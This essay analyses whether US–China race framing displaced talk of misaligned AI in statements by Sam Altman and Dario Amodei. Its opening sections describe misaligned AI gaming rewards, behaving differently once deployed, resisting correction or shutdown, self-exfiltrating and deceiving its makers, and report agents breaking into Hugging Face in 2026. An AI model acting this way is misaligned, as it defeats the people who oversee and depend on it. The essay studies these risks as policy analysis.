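# The US–China AI race and talk of misaligned AI in executives' speech

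## Two kinds of warning and what displacement would mean

Since 2024 the heads of the largest American AI companies have often described the development of AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, above all China. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so in a 2024 newspaper op-ed. The same year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain and hold a lead in powerful AI, then offer its benefits to states that join. In 2023 both men had signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. Critics say that executives dropped that warning when they turned their attention to China. Defenders answer that a person can fear both uncontrolled AI and a hostile government. Executives did start talking about uncontrolled AI again in 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents.

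### AI that escapes control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This requires no malice and can result from ordinary training. Developers often train a system by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. As evidence that systems already knowingly break rules to do so, the paper cites reports of a 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can also see what a system does in training far better than why it does it, so a system with quite different aims can pass the same tests and behave differently once deployed.

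Misalignment is frightening because it could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act so that people can no longer correct or stop them. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system that people have switched off achieves nothing, so a very capable misaligned system would have reason to resist correction. How likely this is remains in dispute. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before the Hugging Face hack, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this.

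Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Developers might catch a misaligned system and fix it before anyone loses control. People can also lose control without any scheming machine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations that hand decisions to AI bit by bit because they fear falling behind less hesitant competitors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained any.

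### The wrong state getting there first

Misuse, by contrast, is people using AI to do harm, with the system doing roughly what they ask. The warning about China grew partly out of concern about misuse. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Triolo, 2025), in The Cairo Review, describes how a general concern with misuse in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern with China in particular, as a state that could misuse AI and could also gain a strategic advantage by being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches capable people at most mental work). A chief executive may therefore talk more about "AI risk" while talking less about misalignment, because the risk in question is a foreign army or a terrorist using a chatbot.

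Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states, usually the US and China, that one side must win. Executives did not invent this framing alone. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the related talk of an AI cold war largely to state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as key to national security.

The strongest case for racing rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. As Amadori and colleagues lay it out, once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. Progress compounds, so a country that enters this phase slightly ahead keeps extending its lead. It uses its better AI to develop better weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or defences that stop nuclear missiles. At some point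 it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals. Anyone who accepts these steps will regard finishing second, even by a few months, as defeat.

Amadori and colleagues call the two outlooks the "dominance doctrine" and the "extinction doctrine", and their comparison shows that the two have much in common. Both camps expect superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) fairly soon, and both grant that nobody could restrain a superintelligence whose aims had gone wrong. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control such a system in time. Those who expect developers to succeed worry about who those developers will be.

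The remedies differ accordingly. Rendall and colleagues observe that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. A race then leaves less time, money and staff for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work on safety together. They want the United States to put safety first, alone and jointly with China, and to avoid provoking a race. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sums up the policy that follows from the race argument as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing. The denial is mostly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to named countries. If a safety rule delayed American companies by six months, people worried about misalignment would see more time for research, while people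 worried about the race would see six months given to China.

Some people want the lead for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard partly because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its margin on alignment work at the critical moment. Others talk about a race in order to warn against it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, has a chapter on the AI race as a source of catastrophe. A speaker who uses the word "race" may therefore want either to win it or to call it off.

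### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), counted more than 350 signatories that day. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed. Neither had any of Meta's leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

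The sentence does not mention China or any other state. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it alongside the American executives. So did Alvin Graylin, then the China president of the electronics company HTC, whose later criticism of the race strategy appears above. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the press release that the danger would require global action and the same effort that countries had put into cooperating on nuclear risks.

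The sentence also leaves out how AI would cause extinction and what anyone should do about it. Amadori and colleagues reasonably treat it as an expression of the extinction doctrine, but someone who worried only about terrorists with AI-designed viruses could have sincerely signed it. An open letter two months earlier had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the signatories in May committed themselves to no measure. As a starting point, the statement does show that three chief executives thought the risk of extinction worth a public signature, and it did not mention a rival country.

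Industry witnesses also frequently invoked competition and hostility between nations in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Some senators then took up the link between unhindered AI development and American values. By 2025 the theme was widespread. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all framed their answers in terms of national security or global competition (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that most of the industry leaders who expected AGI soon were advocating a race to it.

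### What would count as displacement

Displacement means one topic replacing another in what a speaker says, rather than appearing beside it. People often assume it when they should provide evidence for it. In 2023, for example, critics said the extinction warning itself distracted from present harms such as bias and fraud. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that charge largely unsupported, since attention to present harms had held steady or grown and attention is not always zero-sum. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms.

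That is decent evidence, but only about listeners. A listener can add a worry without dropping another, but a chief executive with five minutes before a Senate committee, or a lobbyist who can press three requests on a congressional office, has to choose what to raise. The experiment leaves open whether institutions respond as listeners do, and some complaints about race framing are about institutions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the framing "crowds out" room for more meaningful policy. She could be right about policy even if every executive still mentioned misalignment in every speech.

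People discussing this subject also tend to confuse what executives say, what they believe, and whether their beliefs are consistent. Anyone can check what they say by reading the speeches, but belief is harder to establish. A chief executive may fear misalignment and keep quiet on a lawyer's advice, or emphasize the threat from China to win a contract. Transformer's reporter allows that some may be sincere and others may want government money, looser regulation or investment returns. What people do against their own interests is better evidence of belief than what they say on a stage. Consistency is a separate question from sincerity, so Aschenbrenner's motives don't affect whether his argument is sound. Rendall and colleagues doubt the argument, partly because it assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that an American government would want to use its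 lead to work on safety. An executive who stops mentioning misalignment may still hold compatible beliefs about it and China, while one who always mentions both fears may contradict himself.

Three hypotheses about executives' speech are worth testing. The replacement hypothesis is that executives stopped talking about misalignment because they had started talking about the race. Evidence for it would be the same person talking less about misalignment and more about China on comparable occasions, such as two Senate testimonies. Stronger evidence would be an executive who asked for government involvement citing safety one year and China the next. Evidence against it would be talk of misalignment declining before talk of China began, or declining just as much among executives who seldom mention China. Executives may also have replaced misalignment with a different topic. Amadori and colleagues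 describe another camp, which expects AI to take over much human work without bringing conquest or extinction. If executives turned to jobs, medicine and growth instead, race framing did not displace misalignment.

The addition hypothesis is that executives kept talking about misalignment and added talk of China. Texts that discuss both, and give misalignment as much space and prominence as before, would support it. The Senate hearings favour it slightly, since rivalry between nations was already a theme in the year of the extinction statement. A long essay on China with one perfunctory sentence about safety would count against it. An executive who discusses misalignment on podcasts but only China before Congress would count as a case of addition if all statements were tallied together, even though a senator would see replacement.

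The limit hypothesis is that executives go on warning about misalignment, perhaps at length and sincerely, but ask only for measures that would let the United States keep its lead. Testing it requires reading their requests, since word counts would not show this limit. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Aleksandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) describe the reasoning, which is that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is lagging behind a rival. Evidence for the hypothesis would include proposals that hold only if China does the same, or support for testing and disclosure from people who oppose any slowdown and cite China as the reason. Evidence against it would include an executive calling for a costly slowdown, or carrying one out, without waiting for Beijing. Proof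 that the requests were just as modest before anyone brought up China would also count against it, and the May 2023 statement is a reason for caution on this point because it proposed no policy.

The timing doesn't settle which account is right, because risk talk may have grown quieter after 2023 because of commercial pressure from investors and customers, the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 (when the directors dismissed Altman and took him back within days), or fear of ridicule or legal liability. People were already reluctant to speak before the board crisis. The Center for AI Safety explained in a preamble, which DW noted was more than twice as long as the statement itself (*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), that it published the statement because people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

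## What Altman and OpenAI said, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman's public statements are a useful test of the replacement hypothesis, because if talk of China pushed out talk of misalignment in any one executive's speech, the change should be visible in his. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and fourteen months later he published one of the industry's best-known appeals to beat authoritarian states at AI. He also testified to the Senate in 2023 and 2025, and in March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its requests for national AI policy.

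### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that wanted to write rules for AI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. Early in the hearing, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman one of his own sentences, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

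Altman almost certainly had not meant jobs, since the sentence comes from a 2015 blog post about machines far more capable than people. But he went along with that reading and talked about employment. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, "a tool, not a creature", and predicted that the jobs of the future would be better ones. Marcus told the senators that Altman's worst fear was probably not unemployment, and that Altman had not yet said what it was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen "a lot of different ways", which he did not specify.

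He came closer to loss of control when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman wanted three things:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away;
- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example whether it can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild";
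- audits by independent experts.

Self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. Such a model would be hard to switch off, so Altman was proposing a test for one route to loss of control, though he never used that phrase at the hearing. When Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing regime, Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The biological case is misuse, but manipulation could be either misuse or something a system does on its own, and Altman did not distinguish the two.

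Altman talked about alignment as a matter of choosing values and did not address whether a system would reliably follow them. He told Cory Booker that society and governments should settle "whose values" the systems follow. He told Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, since existing models did not require a new agency. Late in the hearing, he said the senators had spent most of their time on current risks and should also think about more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" off.

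Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is milder. Most of it describes OpenAI's products and precautions, including passages on privacy, children, accuracy and disinformation. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. He came closest in reporting that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested GPT-4's ability to "carry out certain autonomous actions", and that OpenAI was developing tests for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security. He described existing systems as "human-directed". He asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, with standards that a broad range of experts would keep up to date, and to look into international oversight.

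Altman said too little about misalignment in his 2023 testimony to support the story that talk of the race with China later replaced it. A senator, rather than Altman, brought up extinction. Altman may still have been worried about it. Marcus, who sat next to him and had no reason to flatter him, told the senators that Altman was plainly sincere about his fears.

The race also came up at the hearing, though it was mostly in the background. Altman said in his opening statement that "U.S. leadership is critical" if powerful AI is to reflect democratic values, and in writing he promised to help keep the United States in the lead, without naming a rival. He named China aloud once, when Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. He said one danger was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The other was burdening small companies and open-source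 developers with rules that only a firm like OpenAI could handle.

Senators were less restrained than Altman about China. Josh Hawley mentioned it in his opening remarks, and Lindsey Graham told Altman that a world body would never get the problem right without doing something about China. Blumenthal rejected a pause in development and warned that adversaries were "moving ahead". In May 2023, Altman treated China as a reason to design regulation carefully, but he still wanted regulation. He said yes when Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

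He also wanted rules that would bind other countries, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He thought the United States could get other countries to adopt such standards because of its control over the supply of advanced chips and the few companies able to train leading models.

### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", appeared in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Its argument, as it emerges from the quotations in Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, and Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, goes like this:

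1. The world must choose between a global AI that the United States and its allies spread widely and an authoritarian AI, which states or movements use to "cement and expand their power". There is "no third option".
2. The United States leads, but authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it. Altman's evidence was Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading in AI by 2030.
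3. If they succeed, they will force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and hoard the scientific and medical benefits.
4. Nobody can maximise the benefits of AI while minimising its risks unless the democratic vision prevails.
5. Therefore the United States should lead a global coalition, and the countries and technologists who hold the lead must act now.

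The op-ed's argument depends mostly on the claim that there is no third option, which is also its weakest part. By asking in his title who will control AI, Altman assumes that somebody will. Someone worried about misalignment would answer that either a democratic government or an autocrat might build the system first and be unable to control it. Because Altman leaves out that outcome, the op-ed does not address loss of control at all. He also leaves out an agreement between rivals, although he had praised something of the kind to the Senate a year earlier.

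Other steps in Altman's argument are more plausible but don't fully support his conclusion. Putin's remark shows how much one rival leader values leading in AI, but not how likely he is to achieve it. A government can also spy on its own citizens with AI that is some months behind the best, so a US lead would not prevent that harm. Cyberweapons are a better argument for keeping the lead, because both attackers and defenders benefit from having the stronger system.

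Altman's fourth premise matters most for the question of displacement because it makes safety depend on winning the race. Even a reader who accepts it still needs a reason to think the winner would use its lead for safety. Altman proposed nothing like Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for alignment work. He wrote as though the risks would be taken care of if the winner was democratic.

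His four steps were security, infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and global norms. To keep the coalition's lead, he wanted government and companies to develop defences together to stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People who fear misuse also want these defences, because thieves can remove a stolen model's safeguards. On infrastructure, he wanted government to help the private sector build many more data centres and power plants, and he called for investment in training engineers and researchers.

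Altman used "commercial diplomacy" to mean clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, data and code companies could place in data centres abroad. He said some code might be too sensitive to leave the United States. In 2023 he had presented American control of chips as a way to secure common standards, but now he presented it as a way to help one group of countries stay ahead of another.

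The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* reports that Altman wanted new global norms to focus on safety and include the Global South. He mentioned the IAEA again, but now as "just one potential model", and also pointed to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. Another option was to link the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, in countries such as Britain and Japan. Countries that accepted "democratic AI protocols" could then draw on a shared investment fund to expand their computing capacity.

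Altman's op-ed offered the IAEA and ICANN as models, but their powers are very different. IAEA inspectors go into nuclear facilities in countries that deeply distrust one another, while ICANN keeps web addresses consistent and has no power to stop anybody from building anything. An organisation whose members had to accept democratic protocols would presumably leave out China, so it could not check what Chinese laboratories were doing. Altman did not say what the safety standards would protect people from. The only threats he described were hostile governments and hackers who might steal from American companies, and he did not mention developers having trouble controlling their own AI.

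Altman's requests had also changed. In 2023 he asked Congress for an agency that could close his company down, but the op-ed did not ask for licensing, mandatory testing before release or audits. He had come close to citing safety one year and China the next. This is stronger evidence of a change in his requests than in his talk of misaligned AI, since he had said so little about that to the Senate.

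Altman previewed the piece in a telephone interview the day before publication. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he complained that he was not seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" from Washington. He wanted the small-d democratic world "to win here", and he wanted states to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing. He said the next president would have to make substantial decisions about AI, and that OpenAI would work with whoever won the November election. The published interview includes nothing from him about AI escaping control.

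### Replies to the op-ed

The sharpest response on safety came the same day from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the safety component of Altman's agenda "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but never deliver. He said Altman was asking for investments that would benefit his own business while proposing no immediate regulation and making only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. But he agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls.

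The group had a stake in this argument, since it existed to promote mandatory rules. But the four steps support its main charge. Altman asked government to build, protect, negotiate and set up institutions abroad, but he proposed no requirements for OpenAI. "Vaporware" is a little harsh for the idea of linking the safety institutes, which already existed or were starting up, but the part of that proposal with money attached was a fund for computing capacity. In October the Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) repeated that the agenda included no concrete safety proposals.

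Other critics questioned Altman's motives. The Decoder's writer found his worries about authoritarian control reasonable but thought his requests read like a wish list for OpenAI's profits. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to present AI as a "national champion" worthy of subsidy, as every emerging technology sector does. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noted that he worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who made it. She also noted that he didn't mention AI's electricity use or its effect on the climate.

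GZERO attributed the timing of Altman's detailed policy pitch in late July to the presidential election. Kamala Harris had just entered the race and made it close, so Altman could no longer count on a hands-off Republican administration. That is speculation, but it would explain the pitch without any change in what Altman believed about misaligned AI. Problems at OpenAI would also explain it. In May, the Center for AI Policy had drawn attention to the resignation of OpenAI safety researchers, and an executive in that position has reasons to change the subject that are unrelated to China.

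### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that the administration's policies could ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" would continue to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Transformer found that OpenAI invoked China to support every policy proposal in the document. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data.

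Transformer's reading is hostile, and the publication discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors. But its summary of the requests is specific and fits the direction of the op-ed, with infrastructure near the top and the foreign rival as the reason for it.

On copyright, OpenAI did use the race argument to set aside a commercial promise Altman had made to artists. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him about songwriters whose work might end up in OpenAI's models. He told her that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used" and should benefit from the technology. Two years later, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Safety was one of several demands that these companies could resist by citing a foreign rival.

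Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how much it would harm that goal if the United States copied what he described as Europe's heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. He was open to a single, light-touch federal framework, which he preferred to separate state rules, and he spoke at length about the energy and computing infrastructure that American AI would need.

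Altman reversed his position on the main point. In 2023 he had wanted the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a powerful model, and in 2025 he rejected prior approval in a discussion about competition. In his defence, Cruz was asking about heavy-handed regulation in general, whereas the licence Altman had proposed would have applied only to the most capable systems and spared start-ups. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that clumsy regulation might let China catch up. By 2025 that caveat had become his main argument, and he had dropped the licensing proposal.

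The two hearings are about the closest to comparable occasions in Altman's record, but they aren't very comparable, because the first committee wanted help writing rules for AI and the second wanted help winning the AI race. Witnesses mostly answer what senators ask, so some of the change in Altman's testimony reflects a change in Washington, where a new majority had taken over the Senate and a new administration did not want to license AI companies.

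### The briefing of 2017

The dates also count against the replacement hypothesis, because Altman was apparently using the race with China as an argument long before he signed anything about extinction. In a New Yorker profile, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. They discussed the profile in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Transformer recounts that an official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), the intelligence agencies found no evidence of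 such a programme.

This account of private meetings was reported nine years later, so it deserves some caution. The accusation of bad faith needs more, because Altman could have been repeating a rumour he believed. China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, with the 2030 goal that he later quoted in the op-ed, and excitable people could have mistaken that for a crash programme. But if the officials remember the meetings roughly correctly, Altman was already citing a Chinese threat to ask for government money six years before the extinction statement.

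Altman had already used the analogy in May 2015, when he told Elon Musk in an email that AI needed a Manhattan Project, according to Marantz in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz says the enemy in these comparisons changed with the audience, from China when the subject was national security to Google when it was business. The blog post that Blumenthal quoted, about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, dates from the same year. Altman had therefore raised both rivalry and existential risk before OpenAI existed, and he seems to have chosen between them according to his audience.

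That weakens any account in which Altman worried about misalignment until about 2023 and then turned to China. It fits the addition hypothesis better, though each audience heard only part of what he had to say. It does not answer the narrower charge, because a private pitch to intelligence officials in 2017 could not crowd anything out of public debate. An op-ed in The Washington Post or testimony to the Senate could, and the licensing proposal disappeared from those public texts.

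| Date | Audience | Danger named, and who causes it | Request made |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Significant harm from the industry's own technology; also manipulation, novel biological agents and models that copy themselves out | Licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits, international standards |
| July 2024 | Readers of The Washington Post | Authoritarian governments that overtake the United States; hackers who steal models | Security partnerships, data centres and power, clear export rules, global norms with a focus on safety |
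| March 2025 | Trump administration | Chinese AI prevailing over American AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Regulation that costs the United States its lead | Light federal framework, no prior approval, energy and computing infrastructure |

The few policy texts in the table are a poor guide to what Altman thought. In June 2025, a month after he told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous, he published an essay about superintelligence that put solving the alignment problem ahead of making the technology cheap and widely available. Anyone who read only the policy texts would conclude that he had dropped the subject. Searching for particular phrases can also understate what he said earlier, since a search of the 2023 hearing for "loss of control" would find nothing from Altman, although a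 test for models that escape was one of his three proposals.

The texts don't show why Altman's position changed either. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI became a much larger business and a new administration took office in Washington, so he had several reasons to stop asking for licensing rules that could put him out of business. Talk of China may have caused the change, or it may have been the argument that sounded best once he had decided. Comparing him with an executive who kept warning about misaligned AI while arguing just as hard for beating China would help separate these explanations, and Dario Amodei is the obvious candidate.

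## Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei argues for beating China at AI about as forcefully as anyone in the industry, and he also continues to warn that AI systems may not do what their makers want. Both concerns date back to Anthropic's founding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in 2025, he said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought its leaders did not take seriously how hard AI models are to control, or what people and states might do with them.

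He also said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. This is his own account, and it flatters Anthropic. But giving up a head start on ChatGPT would have been expensive, so the delay is some evidence that the concern was sincere.

The long essays Amodei has published since October 2024 are a test of whether talk of China always displaces talk of misalignment.

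### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what "powerful AI" could do for the world in the five to ten years after it arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do on a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Most of the essay covers medicine, mental health, poverty and work. The entente strategy takes up a few paragraphs in a chapter on peace and government.

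Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy. It can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective, which suits autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to stop authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states. In a footnote, he says that the word "entente" comes from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on defence, and that the paper sets out roughly the same strategy.

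The strategy has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up quickly, which means training models with more and more computing power.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
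6. Its worst adversaries become so isolated that they accept the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

Amodei hoped that democracies could turn even a temporary lead into a lasting one and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He called the strategy his current guess and said it would be very difficult.

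Each step depends on a premise, and some of the premises are true only if the AI does what its makers want.

| Premise | Where the strategy needs it | Does it assume that the AI obeys its makers? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive soon, so today's lead matters | Throughout | No |
| More computing power keeps producing more capable AI | Scaling up | No |
| A rival without imported chips falls well behind | Denying chips | No |
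| Better AI gives its owner military superiority | The stick | Yes, because a disobedient army is a danger to its owner |
| The coalition can deliver cures and economic growth to its partners | The carrot | Yes |
| Rivals would rather join than attack or race harder | The final bargain | Partly, because the coalition can promise and threaten only what it controls |

A coalition could gain the lead whether or not its AI obeys, but the lead is worth having only if it does. The coalition could therefore carry out the first three steps perfectly and still end up with a very capable system that it could not control. This might even happen sooner than it otherwise would, because the second step is to scale up quickly.

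Amodei knew he was setting this problem aside. Earlier in the essay he wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and added in brackets that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". Altman's op-ed, published three months earlier, had no such caveat. But Amodei's paragraphs on the entente contain no more about misalignment than the op-ed does, and he does not claim there that the lead would give anyone time for safety research.

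The last premise is doubtful even if the AI obeys, because it requires Beijing to watch a hostile coalition build overwhelming military power and then choose to join it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the whole plan as contrary to America's security interests.

### DeepSeek and the chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the performance of leading American models, in at least some respects, at lower cost. This seemed to undermine the premise that a country without enough advanced chips falls behind. Amodei had called for stronger export controls only weeks earlier, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. In *On DeepSeek and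 Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He wrote that their purpose was to keep democratic nations at the forefront of AI.

He explained the reasoning at the Council on Foreign Relations a couple of months later. Better algorithms cut the cost of producing a given level of intelligence to about a quarter each year. Companies still spend about ten times as much each year, because smarter models are worth more. Amodei said DeepSeek was simply another point on this falling cost curve. It had spent a few million dollars on the model itself, but its research spending and stock of chips were roughly in line with those of American companies.

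Amodei argued that cheaper training makes chips more valuable. If an acceptable model that once cost a billion dollars now costs ten million, a billion dollars will buy a much better one, so it matters more whether a rival can spend that much. DeepSeek had used some smuggled chips, but Amodei thought nobody could smuggle the millions that future models would need. He estimated that Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, was about four years ahead of its Chinese competitor Huawei, and thought China would need ten or twenty years to close the gap. He called the next ten years the critical period for "establishing dominance in this technology".

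Amodei has a good answer to people who thought DeepSeek had made chips irrelevant. If both sides have the same algorithms, the side with more chips can still train a better model. But this doesn't establish how large the lead would be, or that both sides will keep using the same algorithms. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued instead that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei accepted that the controls might stimulate China in the long run. The coalition needs them to work only until powerful AI arrives, so his case for them is stronger if that happens soon.

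Amodei's use of the word "existential" had also changed, so counting how often he said it could mislead. In 2023 "existential" risk mostly meant the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In January 2025 he applied the word to export controls, and at the Council he used it for both national security and the economic effects of AI. He talked about existential matters as much as before, but listeners could no longer tell from the word alone which danger he meant.

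### Talking to China about misaligned AI

Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked Amodei where the United States and China could agree about AI, and whether the Chinese cared about scaling it up responsibly. Amodei said he supported talks but was not especially optimistic. He could imagine the United States and its allies passing laws that restrained their own companies, but found it hard to imagine two rival powers slowing down much when the technology had so much economic and military value.

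He then brought up misalignment as the most likely exception. If a country of geniuses appeared in a data centre, he said, people would ask both who controlled it and what it intended. Developers "grow" these systems more than they build them, so he did not think it safe to assume that the systems would do what their designers or users wanted. He thought misaligned systems could threaten all of humanity, and that rivals might take limited measures against the threat, as they had on nuclear safety. He called the danger speculative at the time but thought strong evidence that it was imminent might make more collaboration with China possible.

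Froman's question invited some mention of safety, but Amodei could easily have answered it with a few words about terrorists. His answer also shows how fears about China and about misaligned AI can fit together, since he saw competition as the normal condition and a shared danger from AI as the best reason for an exception.

Amodei's condition, however, is hard to meet. The dangerous system may already exist by the time the evidence is strong, and a system that can deceive its makers may never produce that evidence.

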